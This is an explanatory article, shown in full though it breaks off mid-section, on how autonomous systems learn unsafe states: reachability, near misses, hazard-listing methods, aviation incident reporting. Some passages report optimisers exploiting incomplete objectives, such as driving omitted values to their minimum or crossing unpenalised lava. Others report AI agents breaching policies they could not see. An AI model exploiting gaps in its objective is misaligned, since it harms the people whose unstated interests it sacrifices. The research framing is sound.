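# Learning what counts as an unsafe state from near misses, corrections and anomalies instead of listing hazards

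## What an unsafe state is, and why a near miss is informative

Designers of an autonomous machine, such as a warehouse robot or a self-driving car, have to decide which situations it must avoid. They usually do this in advance by listing hazards. They think through how the machine could do harm and turn each possibility into a rule, a penalty or a forbidden region. A hazard is a condition or state of a system that can lead to harm, such as an unguarded edge or a distance sensor whose readings arrive late.

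The other method is to infer dangerous situations from evidence. The best-known evidence is the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Research on the subject draws on control theory, accident investigation and reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### Acting under a constraint

Suppose a cart carries crates along a platform towards an edge. Its state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means its distance from the edge and its speed. An action is what the cart does at a given moment, such as speeding up, coasting or braking. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number that measures how well each step served the task, such as one point per crate delivered, and training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible.

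Reward alone is a poor measure of danger. A fast policy that sends the cart over the edge once a month may still earn more reward than a safer one if it delivers many more crates. Subtracting points for a fall helps, but enough extra crates can outweigh the penalty. A constraint, by contrast, is a condition that a policy must satisfy no matter how much reward it gives up.

The standard formal version is the constrained Markov decision process. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, a method for learning safety limits from runs that someone has labelled safe or unsafe, set it out in the usual way. Next to the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s stands a cost C(s, a), together with a budget b. The task is to find the policy that

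maximises E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ b

where t counts the steps, E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

Suppose going over the edge has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and γ is 1. The expected cost is then the probability of a fall, and a budget of 0.01 allows one fall in a hundred runs. The budget limits only the average. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, points out that a policy that keeps to the budget may still fail on any individual run. It also notes that discounting penalises later violations less. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 200 has a cost of only about 0.13, so the same budget would allow about seven such falls in a hundred runs.

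The formula also doesn't specify where C comes from. Assigning a cost to the cart's fall seems easy, but that cost comes late, because the mistake happened earlier, at the point where the cart should have braked.

### The edge and the point of no return

The failure set contains the states in which the harm has already happened, which for the cart means every position beyond the edge. The unsafe set contains all the states from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. It includes the failure set and usually many other states. Control theorists also call it the backward reachable tube, because they can find it by working backwards in time from the failure set.

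A cart moving at speed v with braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the edge is closer than that. At 2 m/s with brakes that deliver 2 m/s², the distance is 1 m. A cart 0.8 m from the edge at that speed is upright and undamaged with all its crates aboard, but it is certain to fall. If worn brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 2 m, so more positions are unsafe even though the edge is in the same place.

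| Speed | Braking | Delay before braking | Unsafe when closer to the edge than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | none | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | none | 2 m |
| 4 m/s | 2 m/s² | none | 4 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m/s² | 0.5 s | 2 m |

The last row includes the reaction delay, which the simple formula leaves out. *A Note on the Security of ITS* (2023), an analysis of car crashes under cruise control, splits stopping distance into the part covered during the driver's reaction delay and the part covered while braking. At 2 m/s, a half-second delay adds as much to the cart's stopping distance as losing half its braking force.

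Speed matters most because the distance needed to stop grows with its square. A textbook passage on robot motion planning, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. To stop in time, it would have to decelerate at about 193 m/s², nearly twenty times the acceleration of gravity. At low speeds the region of inevitable collision is roughly the obstacle itself, but it becomes much larger as speed rises. Roboticists call a single state in this region an "inevitable collision state" (Parthasarathi and Fraichard, 2007, *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*).

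A rule therefore has to include speed as well as position, with numbers that depend on the machine. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that is still within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that careful demonstrations reveal the unsafe set rather than the failure set, and illustrates the difference with a car in a forest. The failure set is where the trees are. The unsafe set is the positions and velocities from which the car can no longer miss them, so it depends on the dynamics, meaning how the car responds to its controls. A map of edges works for any cart, but a map of the unsafe set made for one cart will be too permissive for a cart with worse brakes and needlessly strict for one with better brakes.

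Qadri and colleagues count a state as safe only if some policy is guaranteed to keep the machine out of the failure set, even under the worst disturbance the model allows, such as wind or friction. Suppose the platform is sometimes wet, which cuts the cart's braking from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s², and the cart can't tell when. At 2 m/s, its unsafe set now begins 2 m from the edge. A cart that starts braking 1.5 m from the edge is already in the unsafe set, but if the platform is dry, it stops with half a metre to spare. A machine can therefore pass through an unsafe state unharmed, which is one way for a near miss to arise.

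Terminology varies between papers, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses "unsafe set" for the states that the controller is trying not to enter, which is the failure set. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025), by contrast, notes that a "failure state" often includes every state from which catastrophe is inevitable. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) studies safety filters, which check each action a machine proposes and switch to a backup policy when needed. It uses the related term "recoverable set", which depends on what one specific backup policy can do. If the cart's backup policy brakes gently, at 1 m/s², then a cart 1.5 m from the edge at 2 m/s is outside the recoverable set, even though full braking would stop it with room left over.

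*Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes the standard way to compute an unsafe set, which makes the link to near misses exact. Engineers first define a signed distance to the failure set. For each state, they then work out how small that distance will become under the best control and the worst disturbance. This minimum is the state's value, and the unsafe set contains every state whose value is below zero. For the cart on a dry floor, at distance d from the edge, the value is d − v²/(2a), which is the distance to the edge minus the distance the cart needs to stop.

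### What a near miss adds

An incident is an event in which harm occurred or a safeguard failed. Workplace safety bodies tend to call an event a near miss only if a slight shift in time or position could easily have caused harm, so the mere possibility of harm is not enough. Some of them also count near misses as incidents, which blurs a useful distinction.

A margin is a measured distance from harm, in metres or in seconds. Traffic researchers often use the time remaining before a collision, and *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) derives formulas for it, including for two vehicles braking one behind the other. A cart that starts to brake 1.1 m from the edge at 2 m/s has a margin of 0.55 seconds at that moment. If it stops 0.1 m short of the edge, its final margin is 0.1 m.

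Now suppose the engineers don't know how good the brakes are and have only the record of past runs, all at 2 m/s. In one run the cart braked at 0.3 m and went over. That shows the boundary of the unsafe set is further out than 0.3 m, but it could be at 0.4 m or at 40 m. In another run the cart braked as hard as it could at 1.1 m and stopped with 0.1 m to spare. Stopping took 1 m, so the boundary at that speed is at 1 m. The engineers can also calculate from this that the brakes decelerate the cart at 2 m/s², which gives them the boundary at every other speed. The near miss therefore gives the value function's actual value, 0.1 m, whereas the crash shows only that the value was negative.

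The example gives a boundary of 1 m only because three conditions held. First, somebody measured the 0.1 m. A log entry that reads "stopped in time" would show only that the boundary is closer than 1.1 m. Second, the cart braked at full strength. A gentle stop over 5 m shows little more than that 5 m is enough. Third, the result holds for the floor as it was that day. Rain on the floor would lengthen the stopping distance, and an engineer who still relied on 1 m would lose the cart.

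A well-instrumented crash can be just as informative. If a sensor had recorded that the first cart was still moving at about 1.67 m/s when it reached the edge, the engineers could have computed the same 2 m/s² from the speed it lost over 0.3 m. Much of the information comes from the measurement rather than the escape, and a near miss provides the same information without the wreck. But because the harm didn't occur, somebody has to judge what would have happened. Engineers can calculate that for a cart, but there is no formula for what would have happened if a nurse hadn't noticed the wrong drug at the bedside.

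"Near miss" also has an older technical meaning in artificial intelligence, which helps explain why a learner benefits from closeness to a boundary. It comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*. Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's blocks. The program turned each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching. A teacher showed it an arch made of two uprights with a block across the top, and the program stored its description of the arch as its first model.

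The first example is not much use on its own because, as Winston explains in a later lecture, a visitor from Mars who saw one arch would get a general idea of what might matter but wouldn't know what did. The teacher then shows an almost identical scene in which the uprights no longer support the top block, and says that it is not an arch. The two descriptions have only one kind of difference, so that difference must be the reason, and the program changes "support" to "must support". Next the teacher pushes the uprights together, and the program learns that they must not touch. Both altered scenes are what Winston calls near misses, negative examples that differ from a positive one in a single respect.

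Positive examples, by contrast, loosen the model. *Vision and Description*, an account of the program from the same period, describes a scene in which the teacher accepts a structure with a wedge on top as an arch. The program searches for the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and changes its model to allow any prism on top. After four scenes, it has a workable definition of an arch.

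If a negative scene had differed from the arch in several ways at once, the program could not have identified which difference mattered. According to *Vision and Description*, even good examples could put the program irreparably off track if they were presented in the wrong order. Winston's method relies on a teacher to choose the examples carefully, but nobody chooses the near misses on a factory floor. If a heavily loaded cart almost tips over on a wet floor with a new operator, that one event does not show which of these factors caused it.

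The two senses also fall on opposite sides of the boundary. Winston's near miss is a failure that came close to success, because it is almost an arch but isn't one. A near miss in the safety sense is an event that came close to harm but ended without it. Both lie close to the boundary, where a small difference in the situation changes the verdict. A cart parked 50 m from the edge is safe, but we learn nothing from it about where the danger starts.

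### Write the hazards down, or infer them?

An engineer who knows the cart's brakes, floor and top speed can define the danger well enough by putting v²/(2a) into the controller and adding an allowance for delay. Most machines have no such simple formula. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid any terrain that would flip it over. This requirement is easy to state but hard to turn into a function that a designer could write by hand. More generally, Low and Kumar write that designers would have to anticipate every possible unsafe behaviour to specify the costs and the budget.

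Designers still have to decide how much to list hazards themselves and how much to have the machine infer its unsafe states from evidence. This evidence could come from reports of incidents and near misses, measured margins, the behaviour of careful people, times when a person stops or corrects a machine at work, the machine's own exploration, and anomaly signals, which measure how much the current situation differs from past experience.

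## How designers list hazards, and how the lists fail

Engineers usually list hazards by following a set procedure rather than by free brainstorming. A team goes through the system piece by piece and asks the same questions about each piece. Three of the best-known procedures are failure mode and effects analysis, HAZOP and STPA, which differ mainly in what they treat as a piece. To see how, suppose the cart has a sensor that measures its distance from the edge, a wheel sensor that measures its speed, and a controller that uses both readings to decide when to brake.

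### Three procedures, one cart

In failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, the pieces are components or steps in a process. According to Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a team drawn from several professions usually starts by mapping the process as a flowchart, then lists how each step could fail, with causes and effects. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get the "risk priority number", which it uses to decide what to deal with first. For the cart, worn brake pads with scores of 9 for severity, 4 for probability and 6 for difficulty of detection would have a risk priority number of 216.

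HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. The team looks at each flow in the system and uses a fixed set of guide words to think of ways it could depart from what the designers intended. The flow might be a liquid in a pipe, but the guide words also work for the cart's stream of distance readings. There, "no" means that the readings stop, and "more" means that they overstate the distance. The consultancy Primatech defines "as well as" to mean that everything intended happens along with something else, so the sensor might pick up a reflection from a shiny crate as well as the edge. "Other than" means that something quite different happens, such as the sensor measuring the distance to a passing forklift. Primatech warns teams not to pick deviations by rote from a standard set, because they will probably miss important ones.

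Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because, she argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), older methods assume that accidents come from failed components, whereas software can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers intended. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the system as controllers and the things they control, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out scenarios in which a controller would take them. An action can be unsafe in four ways, shown here for the cart's brake.

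| Brake command | How it could cause harm |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The cart reaches the edge at full speed |
| Given when it should not be | A hard stop on a ramp throws the crates onto someone |
| Given too late | The cart no longer has room to stop |
| Ended too soon | The cart is still moving when the brake comes off |

The last row suggests an example of an accident in which no part is broken. Suppose the controller releases the brake once the wheel sensor reads zero. On a wet floor, the wheels can lock while the cart keeps sliding. The sensor correctly reads zero, the controller releases the brake as programmed, and the cart continues to slide. An FMEA team looking for broken parts could easily miss this.

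### From a list to a number

Engineers have to translate a prose list into a form that can restrain a controller. They can turn an entry into a forbidden region, a set of states the controller must never enter, such as every state in which the edge is closer than v²/(2a). They can subtract a penalty from the reward when the machine does something on the list. Or they can give the entry a cost and a budget, as in the constrained Markov decision process. The translation can introduce errors. "Keep clear of people" may become "stay 1 m from anything the camera classifies as a person", which doesn't protect somebody hidden behind a large box.

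Designers also have to decide how large a penalty should be. Suppose a fast policy delivers 1,200 crates a month with one fall, and a careful one delivers 1,000 with none. At one point per crate, a penalty of 100 for the fall leaves the fast policy ahead by 1,100 to 1,000, and the careful policy scores higher only if the penalty is more than 200. If a new motor raises the fast policy's deliveries to 1,500, the penalty has to exceed 500, although a fall does no more damage than before. The right penalty therefore depends on the rest of the task.

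Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, work this out for a tiny environment in which an agent loses one point per step until it finishes. The goal is two steps away and an unsafe state, which also ends the run, is one step away. If entering the unsafe state costs the same as any other step, the best policy is to go straight there, since that loses one point instead of two. The agent heads for the goal only if the unsafe state costs more than 2 points. For the general case they prove a threshold of

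(R_min − R_max) × D / C

or the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower still. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, D is the longest time that any policy would take on average to finish, and C measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of finishing safely. In the two-step example, this is (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2. Any harsher penalty guarantees that the best policy keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state as low as possible.

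An enormous penalty would satisfy the formula, but it would also slow learning. In a small grid world where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties lengthened training and small ones produced unsafe policies. Their algorithm estimates the penalty as the agent learns, so designers don't have to guess it. But somebody still has to specify which states are unsafe, and the algorithm can't add any they leave out.

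### Comparing the lists with what went wrong

Few people have checked how complete these lists are. In one of the clearest tests, two teams in two hospitals in the same English National Health Service trust separately carried out an FMEA of how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' predictions with three years of incident reports. Of 52 reports about the two drugs, 22 fell within the scope of the analysis, and the teams had listed the type of failure described in 13 of those (59%). Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, which were also the most commonly reported failure. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body. The sample is small, and incident reports are an incomplete record. Shebl and colleagues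 cite a comparison in which reporting systems picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patient records.

A radiotherapy centre in England got a similar result. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, describe a team of seven that spent about 30 hours of staff time listing 36 ways in which lung cancer treatment could go wrong. Over two years, staff reported 38 incidents, and 13 of them were not on the list. Six of these were delays, three were problems with appointment times, and in two, staff failed to take a required image. Gilmore and Rowbottom also cite a study of another kind of radiotherapy in which an FMEA missed 13 of 33 incidents.

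Both hospital studies missed cases in which somebody failed to do something. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that their team's discussions focused more on wrong actions than on delays and omissions. HAZOP's guide word "no" should prompt a team to consider omissions, but HAZOP has other gaps. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods would have identified if a team had applied them to the whole plant. The overall share was 0.55, with 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions and 0.33 for management and information. Suokas and Pyy made these judgements with the accident descriptions in front of them, so hindsight may have made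 the methods look better than they would have been in use.

Leveson reports that Jamal and colleagues directly compared HAZOP and STPA in 2022 on a carbon dioxide removal system at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened. None covered the need to cut off a gas supply valve during a particular kind of shutdown, and this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that had the same early design information and knew nothing of the fire identified the problem. The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and took less than half the time.

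That result is impressive, but the design favoured STPA. The researchers chose a plant where HAZOP had already missed the cause of an incident, so the comparison could not have shown HAZOP catching something that STPA missed. Leveson also has a stake in the method. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) provides independent support. In it, 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used three methods to find safety requirements for software. STPA was more effective than FMEA and than fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to combinations of causes. STPA was also the slowest, unlike at the fertiliser plant, perhaps because the students had learned it only in tutorials.

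Using more than one team or method helps, and comparing their lists shows how much each one misses. For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops on a London clinic service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used SWIFT, a shorter method based on "what if" questions, and found 61. Of the FMEA group's 72 risks, 42 had no match, even a partial one, on the SWIFT group's list, and 33 of the SWIFT group's 61 had none on the FMEA group's list. Each group had only five people and the FMEA session ran three times as long, so the difference isn't entirely due to the methods. Dallat and Salmon tested a different method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* and found that individuals performed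 poorly but that pooling their analyses significantly improved the result.

### Where the lists go wrong

Some hazards are missing because nobody thought of them, often because of a boundary the team drew at the start. Both workshops on the warfarin service worked from a diagram of the tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found that some of the service's most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, and both groups largely missed these. Neither group mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood samples. When patients' understanding of their treatment came up in the FMEA workshop, the group set it aside because it didn't fit the structure of the exercise. A wider diagram would have helped the groups find the risks between services, but it would still have left some things out.

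A team can also think of a hazard and describe it wrongly. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, while staff were warming it with ethylbenzene during a restart. According to Leveson, everyone believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. The same change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions had prevented an explosion.

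The scores given to a hazard can also be wrong. The hospital teams gave most of the failures they listed a severity between 5 and 7, while staff who reported matching incidents rated them all as causing no harm or minor harm. Multiplying the scores adds further errors. Shebl and colleagues point out that a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. A failure with a severity of 3 and other scores of 8 and 8 gets the same total, 192, as one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, although the second would do far more harm. At the radiotherapy centre, calling the wrong patient for treatment had the maximum severity of 10, but it was rare and easy to detect, so it scored 40 overall and ranked 31st out of 36. Unnecessarily coaching a patient's breathing during a scan ranked first, with 400.

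Another problem arises when several steps each pass their own check but are dangerous in combination. At Moerdijk, an automatic protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid from reaching the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. The system worked as designed, but closing the outlet also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same pattern in software agents that handle business tasks. In one of their constructed examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in losses over the past five years. An agent reads a document showing $210,000, the check correctly finds this below the limit, and the application moves on to an automatic quote. A second document then adds a valid claim of $75,000, which brings the total to $285,000,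 but the check has already run. In another example, a purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the first limit, and nothing checks their $270 total against the second.

No single step contains the violation, so checking each step more accurately wouldn't help. Kurady and colleagues accept that running the check last works for a single quantity, but in a long workflow several quantities may become final at different points, and a check that combines them needs the record of the whole run. They propose recalculating each total from the original documents and applying the rule to the complete sequence. They give no figures for how often such violations occur, but their argument is logical and doesn't depend on the frequency.

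The last kind of gap appears when the rule is right but the checker lacks a fact it needs. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives an example in which an AI assistant breaks an organisation's written rules, or "policy". A user asks the assistant to share a folder of welcome documents with a new engineer. One file, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing visible to the assistant indicates this, so it shares the file.

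Wu and Gong built 60 cases of this kind and 60 similar ones in which the action was allowed, then ran five language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. Each model broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases and made errors in 2 to 8 of the 60 safe ones. A check that looked only at the content of what the agent was sending classified 68.8% of the runs correctly. Another checker, which had a record of who each person was and who could see each document, simulated the effects of every action before allowing it and classified 93.0% correctly. That is close to a best case, because Wu and Gong wrote both the test cases and the record, and a real company's records would be less complete. The experiment does show that missing facts accounted for most of the errors, so a more capable model given the same information would still lack them, although it could stop and ask.

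### Why optimisation makes an omission worse

A hazard missing from the list may do little harm if the machine rarely encounters it. Strong optimisation makes an encounter more likely, because a machine searching for more reward will use whatever its instructions leave unprotected. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this claim in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020).

They describe the world by a set of attributes, all of which people value, and give a machine an objective that includes only some of them. They assume that people always prefer more of any attribute if the others stay the same, and that the machine's objective likewise increases with every attribute it includes. All the attributes draw on a limited shared resource, and each has a minimum value. The machine keeps increasing its objective until it can't increase it further.

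Under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. As long as one is above its minimum, the machine can raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resource on an attribute in its objective, so it hasn't finished.

For example, let x be the effort put into delivering crates and y the effort put into handling them carefully, with at most 10 units in total. Suppose people's satisfaction is √x + √y, but the objective mentions only x. The cart starts with 2 units of each, for a satisfaction of 2.83. It first puts the six unused units into deliveries, which raises satisfaction to √8 + √2, or 4.24. It then moves the last two units from careful handling to deliveries, and satisfaction drops to √10, or 3.16. The incomplete objective seems to work well for most of this process. If satisfaction were ln x + ln y instead, it would fall without limit as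 y approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact conditions under which endless optimisation of an incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily low value.

This result depends on its assumptions. If careful handling also made deliveries faster, the two would not compete, and a machine optimizing only for speed would still handle deliveries carefully. A machine that stopped at 8 and 2 would leave people better off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by updating the objective as they see its effects, which is one reason to collect corrections from people while a machine is working.

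*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a well-known example of an omission. A designer with dirt paths and grass in mind writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. The robot is later used somewhere that also has lava. The designer never considered lava, so the reward contains no penalty for it, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through the lava.

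The paper proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the places she had in mind. The method assumes that she is more likely to write a given reward if following it in those places would produce good results by her own standards. It then infers which sets of preferences could have led her to write that reward. Some of them treat lava as harmless and others as a disaster, and the written reward doesn't indicate which is right because there was no lava where she tested it. A robot that plans for the worse possibilities avoids the lava. It would also avoid harmless gravel if the designer had never considered gravel, and this caution works only if the robot's sensors can tell lava from dirt.

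### The case for lists

Lists still have advantages that are hard to get any other way. Anyone can read one and object to it. Shebl and colleagues showed the hospital teams' work to doctors who had taken no part in it, and one of the three who replied noticed that it left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. A reviewer can't inspect a boundary stored in a neural network's weights that way.

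Engineers can also enforce a list before anyone gets hurt. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) catalogues design errors in programs that link AI agents together and presents a tool that looks for them before the program runs. In one such error, two agents pass work back and forth with no way to stop, which in one real case ran up a $47,000 bill. On a test set of 135 faulty programs and their corrected versions, the tool found 84% of the errors, and 91% of its warnings were right. It took 0.7 seconds per program. Chen and colleagues drew the catalogue and the test set from the same collection of bug reports, so the 84% applies to kinds of error that people had already reported, but the tool also found 36 previously unknown errors in real programs.

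The strongest argument for lists is that they can include disasters too rare to learn from. If an accident happens once in 10,000 runs, a record of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The record may contain no near misses either. An engineer who understands the machine can still list the accident on the first day. The radiotherapy team listed treating the wrong patient, an error so serious that hospitals aim never to let it happen, without needing to wait for a case.

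The completeness tests may understate how well lists cover serious hazards, because incident reports mostly describe common, mild events. The matching incidents in the hospital database had caused minor harm at most. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that none of their 38 incidents caused any harm, and that the ones their list missed were of low average severity. A list could miss a third of such events and still cover most of the serious hazards. The hydrogen fire at the fertiliser plant shows that lists can miss serious hazards too, but nobody has measured how often, because disasters are too rare to provide a good sample.

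Lists can improve with evidence. After reading the incident reports, Gilmore and Rowbottom added four entries to their original 36, covering delays caused by absent doctors, late treatment plans, missed images and a software fault that made a plan unusable.

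## Near-miss reports: how an event becomes a recognised hazard

Gilmore and Rowbottom could extend their list because staff had written down what went wrong. A near miss can extend a list in the same way before anyone is harmed, but only if a report reaches people who can act on it.

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, asked NASA to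 create one, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

### One report's path

Suppose a controller clears a plane to "one one thousand" feet and the first officer hears "one zero thousand". The plane levels off at 10,000 feet instead of 11,000. The controller notices and sends it back up, and nobody is hurt.

The first officer has broken a rule, so she needs a reason to report it. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions, though it may still find that she committed a violation. She must have acted inadvertently. The event must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she isn't competent to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. And she must have sent NASA a report within ten days. The FAA also promises not to use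 the report against her, but it can act on what it learns from the controller.

NASA receives the reports because pilots would be less candid with the FAA, which can punish them. NASA staffs the system with retired controllers, retired mechanics, and active and retired pilots, who may not also work for the FAA or an airline. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and sort it by type and urgency. If the captain and the controller have reported the same event, the analysts combine their accounts into one record. They then choose which reports to analyse fully and code those with a fixed set of categories. An analyst may phone the first officer to clear up a detail.

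Her name and address are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA date-stamps the strip, returns it to her as proof that she filed, and keeps no copy. It also removes anything in the text that might identify her or others. After a final check, the coded record enters a public database and NASA destroys the original. This protects her well, but a researcher who later wants to know how tired she was can't ask her. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached, so the system mostly collects events that did not end in an accident.

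If a report describes a danger that still exists, the analysts can send an alert without waiting for the full analysis. Urgent warnings go out as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices. In 2023, one notice concerned a holding pattern, the loop that planes fly while they wait. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed it going in different directions. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy and arranged to correct the charts, since NASA can't order such changes itself.

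The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. The total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 266 from controllers. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, roughly one for every 246 reports, so most reports matter only in combination with others.

### A hazard that emerged from the pile

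The first officer's mistake is common among real crews. George (1991), in *One Zero Ways to Bust an Altitude... Or Was That Eleven Ways*, analysed 191 ASRS reports from 1987 to 1990 in which a misunderstood clearance contributed to a plane ending up at the wrong altitude. In 38% of them, somebody had confused 10,000 feet with 11,000. Every other pair of altitudes accounted for less than 5%.

The reports also contained enough detail to explain the confusion. "One zero thousand" and "one one thousand" sound alike, and they often come among many other numbers. Pilots associate 10,000 feet with 250 knots, which is normally the speed limit below that altitude, so a controller who mentions the speed may make them think of 10,000 feet. A pilot who has misheard will usually repeat the wrong figure back, but a busy controller may not notice. George recommends saying the altitude in two ways, as in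 "one zero thousand, that's ten thousand", which a recent change to the controllers' handbook had allowed.

Pilots already knew something about this problem. George writes that many older pilots had long used the double form, and *Human Factors in Air-Carrier Operations*, Monan's earlier NASA study of missed readbacks, opens with an example of the same mix-up. The pooled reports showed how often this mix-up was reported compared with that of every other pair. A HAZOP team could easily have listed "pilot hears the wrong altitude" but would have had little reason to single out these two numbers.

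The 38% doesn't measure how often crews get this clearance wrong, because the reports don't record how often controllers give it. George notes that controllers around Dallas normally kept departing planes at 10,000 feet and arriving ones at 11,000 until their routes had crossed. Crews there would have heard both altitudes all day. This arrangement also made the mistake dangerous, since an arriving plane that descended too far might meet a departing one coming up.

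### Do near misses have the same causes as accidents?

Near-miss reporting depends on the common cause hypothesis, the assumption that near misses and accidents have the same patterns of causes. One argument for it starts from Gnoni, Marais and Saleh's description of a near miss as an accident sequence that stops early because a few elements are missing. If that is right, whatever started the sequence could also start one that ends in an accident.

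The hypothesis goes back to H. W. Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He is better known for estimating that, out of 330 similar mishaps, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a disabling injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the number of small events would reduce the number of serious ones in proportion.

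That conclusion depends on a stable ratio, and Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, collects evidence that the ratio varies. A later study of more than 1.7 million accident reports found 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury. A German study reported 70,000 near accidents for each death. In oil industry statistics, the number of deaths had a correlation of 0.66 with the number of injuries that kept someone off work, and 0.47 with the number of milder injuries after which the person did other work instead.

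The common cause hypothesis doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Suppose late sensor readings cause 40% of a warehouse's near misses and 40% of its falls. The hypothesis then holds for that cause whether the warehouse has 30 near misses per fall or 3,000. In another warehouse, late readings might cause all the near misses and worn brakes all the falls. Fixing the sensors there would prevent no falls, even if the warehouse had exactly 300 near misses per fall every year.

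Heinrich also classified 50,000 accidents by cause and found similar causes at each level of severity. But he gave each accident only one cause, apparently did all the classifying himself, and didn't check whether anyone else would have agreed. The 1980 edition of his book, with Dan Petersen and Nestor Roos as co-authors, rejected the idea that minor and severe accidents have similar causes, noting that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of lesser injuries.

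Wright thinks this rejection confuses how often events happen with why they happen, and she is right that the ratio proves nothing about causes. The electricity figures still matter in practice because a company that focuses on its most common minor injuries will hardly look at live cables, even though near misses with them may well have the same causes as electrocutions.

### The tests on railways and in aviation

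In her own test, Wright compared 240 events at one UK train company. Of these, 17 caused injury or death, 25 caused damage and 198 were near misses. She assigned the events 750 causes in total, using a scheme of 21 factors such as lapses of attention, fatigue and poor equipment design, and compared each factor's share of the causes across the three levels of severity. When two people coded 14 of the events independently, they agreed on 78% of the causes.

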